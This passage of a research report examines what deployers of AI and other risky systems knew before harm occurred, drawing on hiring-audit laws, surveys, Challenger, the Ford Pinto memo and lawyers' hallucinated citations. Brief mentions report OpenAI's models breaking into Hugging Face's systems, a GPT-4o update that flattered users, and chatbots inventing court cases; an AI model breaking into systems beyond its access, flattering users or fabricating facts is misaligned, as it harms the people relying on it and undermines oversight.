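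When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. Some presumably used no such software. But the legal definition also makes that answer easy to give, because it covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same program while only one has to audit it. An employer's claim to give the score little weight would be hard to believe if its records showed that recruiters almost never advanced candidates whom the software had ranked low.

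There is better evidence that some employers knew their results and hid them. In interviews for a companion study, several auditing firms said that clients had paid for an audit of software covered by the law and then declined to post it. People in the industry also said that many of the tools, perhaps most, fall below the 0.8 threshold. Yet only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. If one in five of all measured ratios was really below 0.8, a low ratio would have to be only about a tenth as likely as a high one to be published. The researchers also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may simply have stopped using the software in the city.

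An employer that reads an audit with bad results, withholds it and keeps using the software unchanged has knowingly accepted a tradeoff. However, the auditors named no clients, so their remarks cannot be used to classify any particular company, and nobody knows how many employers did this.

The law gives employers a reason not to find out whether their hiring software is biased. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and notes that a discrimination suit can cost much more. Publishing a bad ratio gives evidence to people who might sue, so an employer that never commissions an audit avoids that risk and saves the fee. Diamantis described companies in a similar position, which are safer in court without an internal audit. The researchers call this a strong incentive toward deliberate ignorance, but they did not show that any employer had acted on it. Some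 New York employers responded to the law by giving up the software. One told the researchers so, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes others that shied away from it.

### The audit of the law's enforcement

In December 2025 New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of how New York City enforces its AI hiring law. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that state auditors checked 32 companies and found 17 cases of potential non-compliance, whereas the city had found only one.

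Two public bodies applied the same law and reached very different results, which is a reason for caution about every compliance rate in this area. The difference also suggests that null compliance hides a good deal of real non-compliance, although the word "potential" allows that some employers may have had a good explanation. The Comptroller was auditing the city department and did not need to establish why an employer had posted nothing. He said in a press release, reposted in 100 Percent Bronx's *New Yorkers Deserve a Transparent Hiring Process* (2025), that the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. An employer that kept quiet was therefore unlikely to be caught, whatever its reason. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department has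 agreed to most of the recommendations.

### Recruitment tools in the United Kingdom

The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited companies that develop or provide AI recruitment tools. It published the results in November 2024 and made almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others inferred a candidate's gender or ethnicity from their name.

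Filters are deliberately designed, so their suppliers must have known what they could do, but may not have known how recruiters would use them or that they might be unlawful. The employers who bought the tools may have known less. The regulator was checking compliance with data protection law, which does not depend on what suppliers or employers believed. The audits therefore do not show which of the three states of knowledge applied to deployers.

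### From missing assessments to a base rate

It is tempting to take the Dutch figures and conclude that about half of AI harm comes from deployers who never looked. That would be right only if assessed and unassessed systems were equally likely to do harm. Let u be the share of systems without an assessment, and k the number of times as likely such a system is to do harm as an assessed one. The share of harmful systems that nobody had assessed is then

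u × k / (u × k + 1 − u)

If 54 per cent of systems are unassessed and these are twice as likely to do harm as assessed ones, because nobody took precautions, they make up 70 per cent of harmful systems. If 28 per cent are unassessed and these are half as likely to do harm, because agencies skip assessments mainly for small trials, they make up 16 per cent. No audit has measured how likely unassessed systems are to do harm compared with assessed ones.

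Written assessments can also be falsely reassuring. Robodebt went ahead despite an internal analysis that had exposed the flaw in income averaging. A survey that recorded only whether anyone had analysed the system might have counted Robodebt as assessed.

It is harder to say how many of the missing assessments reflect deliberate ignorance. If agencies skipped assessments to avoid bad news, the riskiest systems should lack them most often. The Dutch figures seem to show the opposite. About a third of the 30 high-risk systems had no assessment, compared with roughly 56 per cent of the other 257, assuming that the Court counted "did not know" as a missing assessment in both groups. That pattern looks more like neglect of systems that seemed harmless. But the agencies chose the risk classes themselves, and an agency that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have put its system in a low class. Outsiders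 could run a fairer test by classifying the systems from descriptions of their purpose and then comparing how often each class lacked an assessment.

An AI system's purpose also matters because deliberate ignorance requires grounds for suspicion. A Dutch agency that used AI in 2024 to pick people for fraud checks had obvious grounds, because the childcare benefits scandal had brought down the government three years earlier. Organisations told the Court that a full assessment takes a lot of time and that they were unsure when it was good enough. Those are fair complaints, but a quick scan takes much less time. Skipping even the quick scan would come close to deliberate ignorance for a fraud model, but not for software that transcribes interviews. The Court's report does not break down the missing assessments by purpose, so the number of agencies that came close to deliberate ignorance is unknown.

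A single audit also shows little about what a deployer does after a warning, but repeated audits can show more. In 2023 DiNapoli's office found that New York City agencies were using AI without "an effective AI governance framework" (City & State, 2023). A newer audit by the same office drew attention to the city's reliance on agencies to report their own AI tools (City & State, 2026). The city replied that it was reviewing the recommendations and that its latest annual report had listed a record number of tools. City leaders have known since 2023 that they lacked a reliable way to find out what agencies' AI tools do, though they may still not know what a particular tool does.

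## Studies of organisations and of the people who deploy AI

Auditors can check whether an organisation wrote an assessment, but its staff may have thought of dangers that no document mentions. Some researchers have therefore asked the people who build and approve AI systems what worried them. Others have studied how disasters happened at organisations that had many warnings.

### What developers worry about

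Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, compared recorded harm with the concerns of developers who build software on pre-trained models published by others. They interviewed 16 developers for about an hour each, surveyed 86 others, and sorted 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database by the concerns raised in the interviews.

| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Survey respondents who rated it very or extremely important | Share of incidents |
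|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 78% | 32% |
| Unreliable performance | 8 | 87% | 50% |
| Leaks of private data by the model | 8 | 87% | 2% |
| Problems in the data used to adapt the model | 7 | 97% | 8% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 81% | 31% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 87% | 28% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that developers are generally well aware of possible failures but pay too little attention to misuse. Irresponsible use received the lowest average rating in the survey, 4.21 out of 5. But the highest was only 4.56, so respondents thought every item was important.

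Only 6 of the 16 interviewees brought up irresponsible use themselves, while 81 per cent of survey respondents called it important when they saw it on a list. The two groups were different people, which may explain part of the gap, but people can also recognise a danger as important when they read about it, even if they had never thought of it before. Unawareness, as defined here, depends on what a deployer had identified before its decision, so an open question measures it better than a list does.

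The interviews also suggest why some developers are unaware of risks. Fourteen of the 16 developers tested their software for failures, but only five described studying the model's known risks. Tests designed without studying those risks will mostly find familiar failures. One developer said of choosing a model from Meta, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". Another said he fixed the problems he saw and not those he hadn't expected.

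One developer said that making a system safer often meant sacrificing something else. In the survey, 64 per cent of respondents agreed that such tradeoffs were a challenge, and 86 per cent agreed that gaps in technical knowledge were. These percentages don't show how much harm came from accepted tradeoffs and how much from ignorance, because respondents could agree with both statements and the survey did not link any of them to an incident. People also find it easier to admit that they lacked knowledge than that they put speed before safety.

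### People who raised risks and were overruled

People who know about a risk often have no power over whether a product launches. Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who were trying to introduce ethical practices in technology companies (*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, 2023). The interviewees struggled to get attention in organisations built around product launches, and had little influence when they raised concerns they could not quantify. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they depended on. *It's about Power* (Widder and colleagues, 2023), based on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews, also found that many software engineers had ethical concerns but could not resolve them, partly because they feared for their jobs.

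These studies are good evidence that people in some organisations have identified a harm, but weaker evidence of what the decision-makers believed. A manager who overruled an engineer may have agreed about the danger and accepted it as a tradeoff for launching the product, or may have thought the engineer was exaggerating. In the second case the manager may have misjudged the risk, although some overruled engineers will have been wrong. The engineer usually hears only that the launch is going ahead, not why.

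### What business surveys can count

Surveys of executives reach people closer to the decision. According to *Human by Design* (2026), a report by the British standards body BSI, 75 per cent of organisations had experienced an AI failure in the previous year and only 38 per cent had an AI governance programme. Both figures come from BSI's study *The cost of AI failure*, which Mills (2026) dates to October in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*. If they describe the same organisations, at least 37 per cent had both a failure and no programme. As with missing risk assessments, the lack of a programme doesn't mean those organisations were unaware of the risk. BSI sells certification and training, so it has a commercial interest in finding a gap.

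The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. BSI's 2025 survey found that 32 per cent of executives felt AI had been a source of risk or weakness for their business. The true rate of trouble is unlikely to have more than doubled in a year. An executive may count a chatbot's wrong answer as a "failure" without regarding AI as a weakness of the business.

Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, reports an IBM-commissioned survey of 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Four in five said that an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year. Of those, 40 per cent said the organisation had changed its AI governance policy in response. So in roughly half of all the organisations, leaders heard about an incident but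 did not change the policy. Leaders who kept using the system after that knew about that kind of harm, but they may have repaired the system without needing a new policy.

No survey can measure the risks that respondents don't know about. Naming a risk in a questionnaire tells respondents about it. If the questionnaire leaves the risk out, respondents who don't mention it may not know about it, may have forgotten it or may want to finish quickly. Executives asked to count failures can likewise report only the ones they noticed. Before the lawsuit over Arkansas's home-care program, its officials could truthfully have told a surveyor that they knew of no programming errors.

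In a better study, researchers would ask deployers before launch to list the harms they expect, seal the lists, and later compare them with what happened. Securities filings allow a rough version of this comparison, but lawyers would have less reason to pad a confidential list or leave harms out of it.

### How the Challenger engineers came to accept the danger

Sociologists who study disasters have better evidence than questionnaires, because official investigations have published thousands of pages of internal documents. The best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. In the cold, a booster rocket joint sealed with rubber O-rings failed and let hot gas escape. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching at such a low temperature.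 NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the problem back through years of earlier flights. She found that engineers had repeatedly gone through the same steps:

1. They found a sign of danger, such as an O-ring that hot gas had eroded, although the design allowed for no erosion.
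2. They officially acknowledged that the risk was greater than they had thought.
3. They analysed it and found reasons for thinking it tolerable. Tests suggested that a ring would seal even with deeper damage, and there was a second ring behind the first.
4. They officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew and came back.

The next damaged ring looked like a known problem, even if the damage was somewhat worse. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from their own safety standard as normal because nothing terrible has followed from it.

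The shuttle programme's 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident were weak evidence of how safe the shuttle was. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100 per flight, while managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. The chance that all 24 flights would succeed was still 79 per cent if the engineers were right, and close to 100 per cent if the managers were.

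### Why Vaughan rejected the knowing gamble

Many people had concluded that NASA's managers knew the launch might kill the crew and took the risk to stay on schedule. Sociologists call this the "amoral calculator" model, in which decision-makers weigh the advantages and disadvantages of breaking a safety rule and break it when the advantages are greater. The model describes the harshest kind of knowingly accepted tradeoff.

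Vaughan rejected that explanation after examining the records. NASA's rules allowed some of the apparent violations, such as waivers of safety requirements. Engineers and managers had reported the erosion to their superiors in formal reviews before flights. Thiokol's engineers had recommended accepting the risk on earlier launches, so the managers were not simply suppressing a settled engineering opinion. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, summarise her conclusion that the people who authorised the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. Production pressure still mattered, because it had reversed the burden of proof, so that engineers that night had to show that the flight was unsafe.

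This makes it harder to separate misjudged risk from accepted tradeoff. NASA managers accepted a risk that they thought was tiny. Their estimate was well below what the evidence supported, so under the coding rule the launch was a misjudged risk. But a coder who searched NASA's signed documents for phrases such as "acceptable risk" would find the erosion described that way, and could record the launch as an accepted tradeoff.

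The larger problem is that the inequality B > s × p × L treats the benefit and the believed probability of harm as separate quantities. In Vaughan's account, the wish to fly influenced how people read the evidence about p. A deployer under pressure may lower its estimate of the danger so far that it never sees a choice between the project and safety.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial example, Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's risk department ran a test showing that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and responded by changing assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, customers rushed to withdraw their money and the bank collapsed. The revised model could look the same whether the staff believed the new assumptions or chose them to make the warning disappear. The first would be a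 misjudgment of risk, while the second would be closer to deliberate ignorance or an accepted tradeoff.

Gradual change also makes it hard to say which decision to code. Suppose a company lets a system's error rate rise by half at each of six reviews, each time comparing it only with the rate at the previous review. The final rate is more than eleven times the original, although each review approved a much smaller rise. A coder can compare the final rate with the company's original standard, then look for evidence that the people who relaxed the standard understood the added danger. They accepted a tradeoff if they understood it, and misjudged the risk if they thought the system was about as safe as before.

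Robodebt fits this pattern better than most AI cases, because its designers saw mass income averaging as more of the same.

### Known hazards and AI companies

Kroll and colleagues give ignorance a smaller role. They argue that the hazards behind disasters such as Challenger, Chernobyl and Bhopal were well known beforehand, and that organisations failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons. The recurring problems they identify include poor perception of risk, constant rush and a culture in which nobody wants bad news.

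They write that "some" people across NASA's many teams and contractors understood the O-ring risk, but don't specify who. This is the familiar problem of knowledge being split up within an organisation. Misjudging a risk is also different from recognising it and ignoring it. Their examples include both misjudgments and possible tradeoffs, so they don't show that knowingly accepting a risk is the usual cause.

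Barkett and colleagues apply the concept of normalised deviance directly to AI companies. They draw four mechanisms from research on the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structures that stop information reaching decision-makers, and the weakening of independent oversight. They argue that all four now operate in the leading AI companies. The AI examples in the two papers are based on very different kinds of evidence.

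| AI example | Basis | What it shows about knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A health-care algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs (Kroll and colleagues) | Published study of the algorithm | The developers worried about bias but missed its source |
| Instagram and teenage girls' mental health (Kroll and colleagues) | A former employee's testimony | Researchers knew of the harm; she alleged that the company ignored their findings |
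| AI safety reviews lack the power to stop a release (Kroll and colleagues) | General statement | Nothing about a particular company |
| Safety researchers left AI companies in protest (Barkett and colleagues) | Public statements and Senate testimony | Some staff thought products were taking priority over safety |
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems (Barkett and colleagues) | OpenAI's own report | The controls failed, but not that standards had slipped beforehand |
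| People urging caution at AI companies bear the burden of proof (Barkett and colleagues) | Analogy with NASA | Nothing about a particular decision |

The health-care algorithm is the best-documented example of a misjudgment. It used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States have less money spent on their care for the same conditions, so the algorithm treated them as healthier than they were. Its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias, but they chose a measure that kept them from seeing it.

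The burden-of-proof claim is the most important part of the analogy with Challenger and has the least direct support. Barkett and colleagues mostly cite general discussions of an AI race, including a theoretical model and a philosopher's book, and none of the works they cite for the claim is a record of a launch meeting. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would have been better evidence because it describes a release that went ahead despite testers' doubts, although one such decision wouldn't show that OpenAI's standards had been drifting for years.

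Barkett and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They chose their three disasters because the records were unusually full, and they say the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they end in failure. They also accept that resignations and revised safety policies could come from organisations that are learning. They propose a test of whether companies are learning or letting standards slip. Changes to safety policies should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, but should follow competitors' moves and make the policies more permissive if standards are slipping. The policies are public and dated, so researchers could run this test now.

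CSET's finding that most incidents were accidents is what one would expect from normalised deviance, but also from plain ignorance.

### Hindsight bias

The main objection to all this work is that people who know how a story ended exaggerate how predictable the ending was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a passage about the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read the passage without an ending, and four other groups each read that a different outcome had occurred. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

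| Outcome | Average estimate without an ending | Average estimate by those told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Each estimate rose by about 15 to 23 percentage points, although at most one of the four endings could be true. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their estimates were still too high.

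In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski found the same problem in legal judgments. Three-quarters of the people who considered a flood risk in advance thought it too small to justify further precautions. Most of those told that the flood had happened called the decision not to take them negligent. An instruction warning them about hindsight made no significant difference.

Knowing about a disaster also leads investigators to look for warnings, and large organisations produce many warnings that are not followed by a disaster. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 launches end in disaster, and that someone objected in writing before 9 of those 10 and before 297 (30 per cent) of the 990 safe launches. An investigator who studied only the disasters would find a warning in 90 per cent of them, but only 3 per cent of the launches that drew an objection ended in disaster. The hazard was "well known"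 in the 9 cases, yet a manager who read an objection at the time would have been right to think disaster unlikely.

Hindsight can lead a coder to read a vague remark as a clear warning, and so to code an unaware deployer as having known of the risk. It can also lead a coder to mistake an accepted tradeoff for a misjudged risk. For example, a deployer that estimated a 5 per cent chance of harm when the evidence supported 6 per cent was roughly correct. A coder who knows that the harm occurred may feel that the evidence supported 25 per cent and conclude that the deployer badly underestimated the risk. This error is especially likely in the codes for OpenAI's and Anthropic's agent tests, because neither company has published a risk estimate from before the incidents.

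Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it, so coders shouldn't see the outcome of the case they are judging. One person can remove everything written after the decision, and a second can estimate the risk from what remains. The file should be mixed with files on similar decisions that ended well, so that the second coder can't assume there was a disaster. This won't work for Robodebt or the Tesla crashes, which any coder will have heard of. For famous cases, the best protection is to rely on numbers that the deployer had at the time, such as Human Services' finding that averaging nearly always gave a different answer from a manual calculation. Writing down reasons why the harm might not have happened also helps. Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that imagining how a different result could have come about reduced the bias.

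### The Ford Pinto memo

A company's own document that puts a price on human lives can look like conclusive proof of a knowingly accepted tradeoff. The most famous example is a 1973 Ford memo. The Pinto, a small car Ford launched in 1970, had a fuel tank that could rupture and burn in a rear-end collision. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* published the memo's figures in an article called "Pinto Madness". Many readers concluded that Ford had calculated that paying for deaths would be cheaper than repairing the Pinto.

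The memo compared the cost of a safety improvement with the harm it would prevent:

| | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the improvement** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137 million** |

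The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the usual reading was wrong. Ford had prepared the analysis for NHTSA, which was considering a rule on fuel leaks. The analysis concerned rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered cars and light trucks sold across the American industry. Ford took the value of a life from NHTSA's figures. The $49.5 million was an estimate of the loss to society, not of what Ford would pay to victims.

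Ford counted the whole loss, which sets s to 1 in the earlier inequality. Its calculation may still have been bad. The improvement would have been worth its cost if a life was worth more than about $690,000, and American regulators now use much higher values, even after adjusting for inflation. But a low value for a life is a mistake or a moral disagreement about the size of the loss, not evidence that Ford planned to leave other people to bear it.

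Ford wrote the memo about three years after the Pinto went on sale, so it can't show what managers believed at launch. It does show that by 1973 some Ford staff had thought about people burning to death after fuel leaks, which is relevant to the company's later decisions about its cars. It gives no estimate for the Pinto and doesn't show whether the managers responsible for that car had read it.

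Even with the story of the memo corrected, other evidence suggests that Ford accepted a tradeoff. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Pinto fire, citing Ford's own crash tests, which had revealed the weakness of the fuel system, and inexpensive repairs that the company had put off. This is much better evidence than the memo because it concerns the Pinto itself and the danger at issue. However, Dennis Gioia, who had coordinated recalls at Ford, later wrote that he had voted against recalling the Pinto because the reports of fires had not seemed to him to form an unusual pattern. He resembles Vaughan's engineers more than the amoral calculator, although he was writing from memory and had a reason to explain himself.

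A table of expected injuries in an AI company's files proves by itself only that somebody at the company had thought about injuries. A coder who finds one should therefore establish which system and which harm it describes, who wrote it and why, and whether the people deciding on the launch saw it in time.

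## What training, evaluations and disclosure change

Training, evaluations and disclosure can all correct a deployer's beliefs. In the inequality B > s × p × L, they can raise an estimate of the probability of harm (p) or the size of the loss (L) that was too low, or lower an estimate of the benefit (B) that was too high. They should therefore help most when a deployer is unaware of a risk or has misjudged it. A deployer that already estimates the risk correctly has nothing to learn from them, but publishing what it knows can still change its decision, because publicity can make it bear a larger share (s) of the loss.

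### AI literacy and reliance on advice

Training should mainly reduce ignorance, since a manager who has learned that chatbots invent facts can plan for it. Most experiments have tested whether people who know more about AI are better at deciding when to follow its advice, so they provide only indirect evidence about how managers decide whether to launch a system.

Hoffmann warns that knowledge can make people too wary, so that they distrust good advice. Her evidence is an experiment reported by Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. The researchers asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and twelve with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. The researchers had deliberately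 made a third of the recommendations wrong.

In one experiment, clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for those who were "extremely familiar". The clinicians scored 0.36 both with and without advice, on a scale where 1 means always choosing the drug that experts thought best. Following every recommendation would have scored 0.67. Clinicians more familiar with machine learning tended to score lower and feel more confident. But they had rated their own familiarity and nobody had trained them, so the experiment doesn't show that a course would have the same effect.

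Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023) found that people's reliance on AI first rises with their knowledge of it and then falls. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them change their answers after advice from an AI system or a human analyst. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore make people trust AI more than no course would. Some of the advice was right, though, so switching was not always a mistake.

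*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a chatbot's answers critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent and the others 85 per cent, and the gap was 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. The trial shows that trained doctors can still be misled by wrong advice, but not how much the training helped, because every doctor had taken it.

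Professional experience doesn't fully protect people from wrong AI suggestions either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

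Some training changes how people behave. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students who had attended a workshop accepted vague suggested prompts 52 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for other students. When they did accept one, they asked follow-up questions about twice as often. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), training people to write better prompts made a chatbot less likely to repeat their mistakes, but some of their errors still appeared in its advice.

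The European Union nevertheless made training a legal duty. Article 4 of the AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, requires developers and deployers to do what they can to give staff who work with AI a sufficient level of "AI literacy". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping this duty and having the Commission and member states encourage such training instead, so the text may have changed since. The experimental evidence suggests that a company could meet the original standard and still have staff who accept bad advice.

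### Teaching with incident records

Records of past harm address unawareness more directly, because they show deployers harms they may not have imagined. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) argues that AI failures recur partly because practitioners haven't heard of earlier ones. In one example, Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, and Meta's labelled videos of Black men as primates in 2021. But Google's error had been news around the world, so someone at Meta very likely knew of it.

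Feffer and colleagues tested the database in an 80-minute university class. Each student browsed ten incidents, and teams then looked for an incident missing from the database. Of the 30 students who answered questionnaires before and after the class, two-thirds said it had made them more motivated to take the course. After the class, more students named safety and accountability as their most urgent concerns, and fewer named fairness, privacy and transparency. The study had no control group, and two of the three researchers helped to teach the course, so students may have wanted to please them. The researchers did not track whether the students later built or bought safer systems in their jobs.

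*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that works closer to the launch decision. It compares a planned product with 2,034 past incidents, picks the most relevant ones and describes how something similar might happen again. After using it, 21 people familiar with AI considered a wider range of risks. This is direct evidence about unawareness, but the participants weren't launching anything, so the study can't show whether they would have acted on the risks they found.

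### Lawyers who file invented citations

Lawyers offer a natural test of whether awareness of a harm is enough to prevent it. A law firm that lets its staff use a chatbot is a deployer, and the harm is easy to recognise. When the chatbot invents court decisions and a lawyer cites them, the client, the opponent and the judge all lose time and money. In June 2023 a New York judge penalised two lawyers for this in *Mata v. Avianca*, and newspapers around the world covered it. The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would "inoculate" other lawyers, but he later called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025).

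The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions that deal with such material. It had 116 cases in May 2025, according to Willison, and 712 in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries involving a lawyer:

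| Year | US entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 |

If lawyers made this mistake only because they hadn't heard of it, the publicity should have made it rarer. But the count can't show whether it did, because many more lawyers now use AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. The survey figure doesn't measure how much each associate used it, which may also have increased. The 2026 entries amount to about 466 a year, or 2.25 times the 2025 figure. If the number of court filings written with AI tripled over the same period, the rate of recorded mistakes per AI-assisted filing would have fallen by a quarter.

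Detection may have changed too. Judges and opposing lawyers have more reason to check citations than they did in 2023, and Charlotin invites readers to send him cases, so the list may grow partly because it is well known. It also includes people representing themselves, who account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries and are much more likely than lawyers never to have heard of the problem.

Judges' findings are better evidence of what the lawyers knew. In *Mata*, the lawyer who had used ChatGPT testified that he hadn't realised it could make up cases, which fits unawareness. But he and his colleague stood by the decisions even after their opponents told the court that they couldn't find them. The judge found that the two had acted in bad faith, partly through "acts of conscious avoidance", which fits deliberate ignorance. A Colorado lawyer, Zachariah Crabill, discovered his false citations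 before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern, but that doesn't show what he knew when he filed them.

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal case in Alabama, the lawyer at fault acknowledged knowing about the limits of AI in legal research. His firm had rules on its use, but he was in a hurry and didn't check its output. He would have learned little from more training on the risk. England's High Court similarly observed in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025) that lawyers had plenty of guidance on the dangers of AI and that guidance "on its own is insufficient".

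Some lawyers know that ChatGPT invents cases but trust products made for their profession. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which specialist legal tools gave false or misleading answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), where a lawyer had used a specialist tool, the appeals court warned that the risk remained even with tools from trusted companies. Lawyers who believe these tools have solved the problem are misjudging the risk, and training could still help them by teaching the actual error rates.

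### Whether a test would have found the harm

Evaluations should mainly correct misjudged risk, because they replace a guess about p with a measurement. They can reveal an unknown harm only if someone thinks to test for it or happens to notice it. The table lists some of the coded cases, each with a check the deployer could have run beforehand using methods available at the time.

| Case | Available check | Did the deployer make it? |
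|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Compare averaged debts with hand calculations | Yes, and nearly all differed |
| Arkansas home care | Work through sample patients by hand | Apparently not |
| Uber's test cars | Watch a sample of footage of lone operators | Seldom, and mostly after a complaint |
| Rite Aid | Count false matches in a few shops | No, according to the FTC |
| GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Score sample conversations for flattery | No |

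Each check would probably have revealed the problem. Four of the five deployers didn't do the check, or did it too rarely to learn much, so better testing might have changed their decisions. The Australian officials did theirs and went ahead with a method they regarded as routine.

This looks easier in hindsight than it was, because a team preparing a launch has to choose from hundreds of possible tests. An impact assessment is meant to help them choose. The deployer describes how it will use the system, asks the people affected what could go wrong, and decides what to test or change. Hoffmann recommends such assessments for harm that a system causes in its setting while working correctly. Starbucks employees, for example, could have explained before the launch what irregular hours would do to them. The argument is sensible, but Hoffmann cites no study that measured whether assessments reduce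 harm.

Even a well-chosen test may give a different result from real use. Feffer and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of machine-learning practitioners in which more than half had discovered serious problems only after deployment. One reason is that the people or conditions differ. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used program for predicting sepsis on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. It ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 76 to 83 per cent its developer had reported and the 50 per cent expected by chance. The program missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. A hospital that relied on the developer's figures would have misjudged the risk, and it could have found this out by first running the program on its own patients without showing staff the alerts.

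Rare harms are hard to find in any test of practical size. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing. Testers would need about 300,000 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. If a test of 1,000 conversations finds none, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a chatbot would give 30,000 dangerous answers in ten million conversations.

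Testing the system alone can also mislead when people make the final decision. In the antidepressant experiment, the simulated model scored 0.67 by itself, but clinicians using it did no better than clinicians without it. A hospital that evaluated only the model would have wrongly expected a large benefit.

### Systems that did not work

That benefit is B in the inequality, and deployers can misjudge it as badly as they misjudge the risk. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that regulators, researchers and journalists too readily assume that AI products work. They started with more than 800 cases in the AIAAIC repository and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology caused the reported harm. Some systems were built for impossible tasks, such as reading a person's character from their face. Others had faulty designs, broke down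 in conditions their makers hadn't expected, or never had the abilities the seller advertised.

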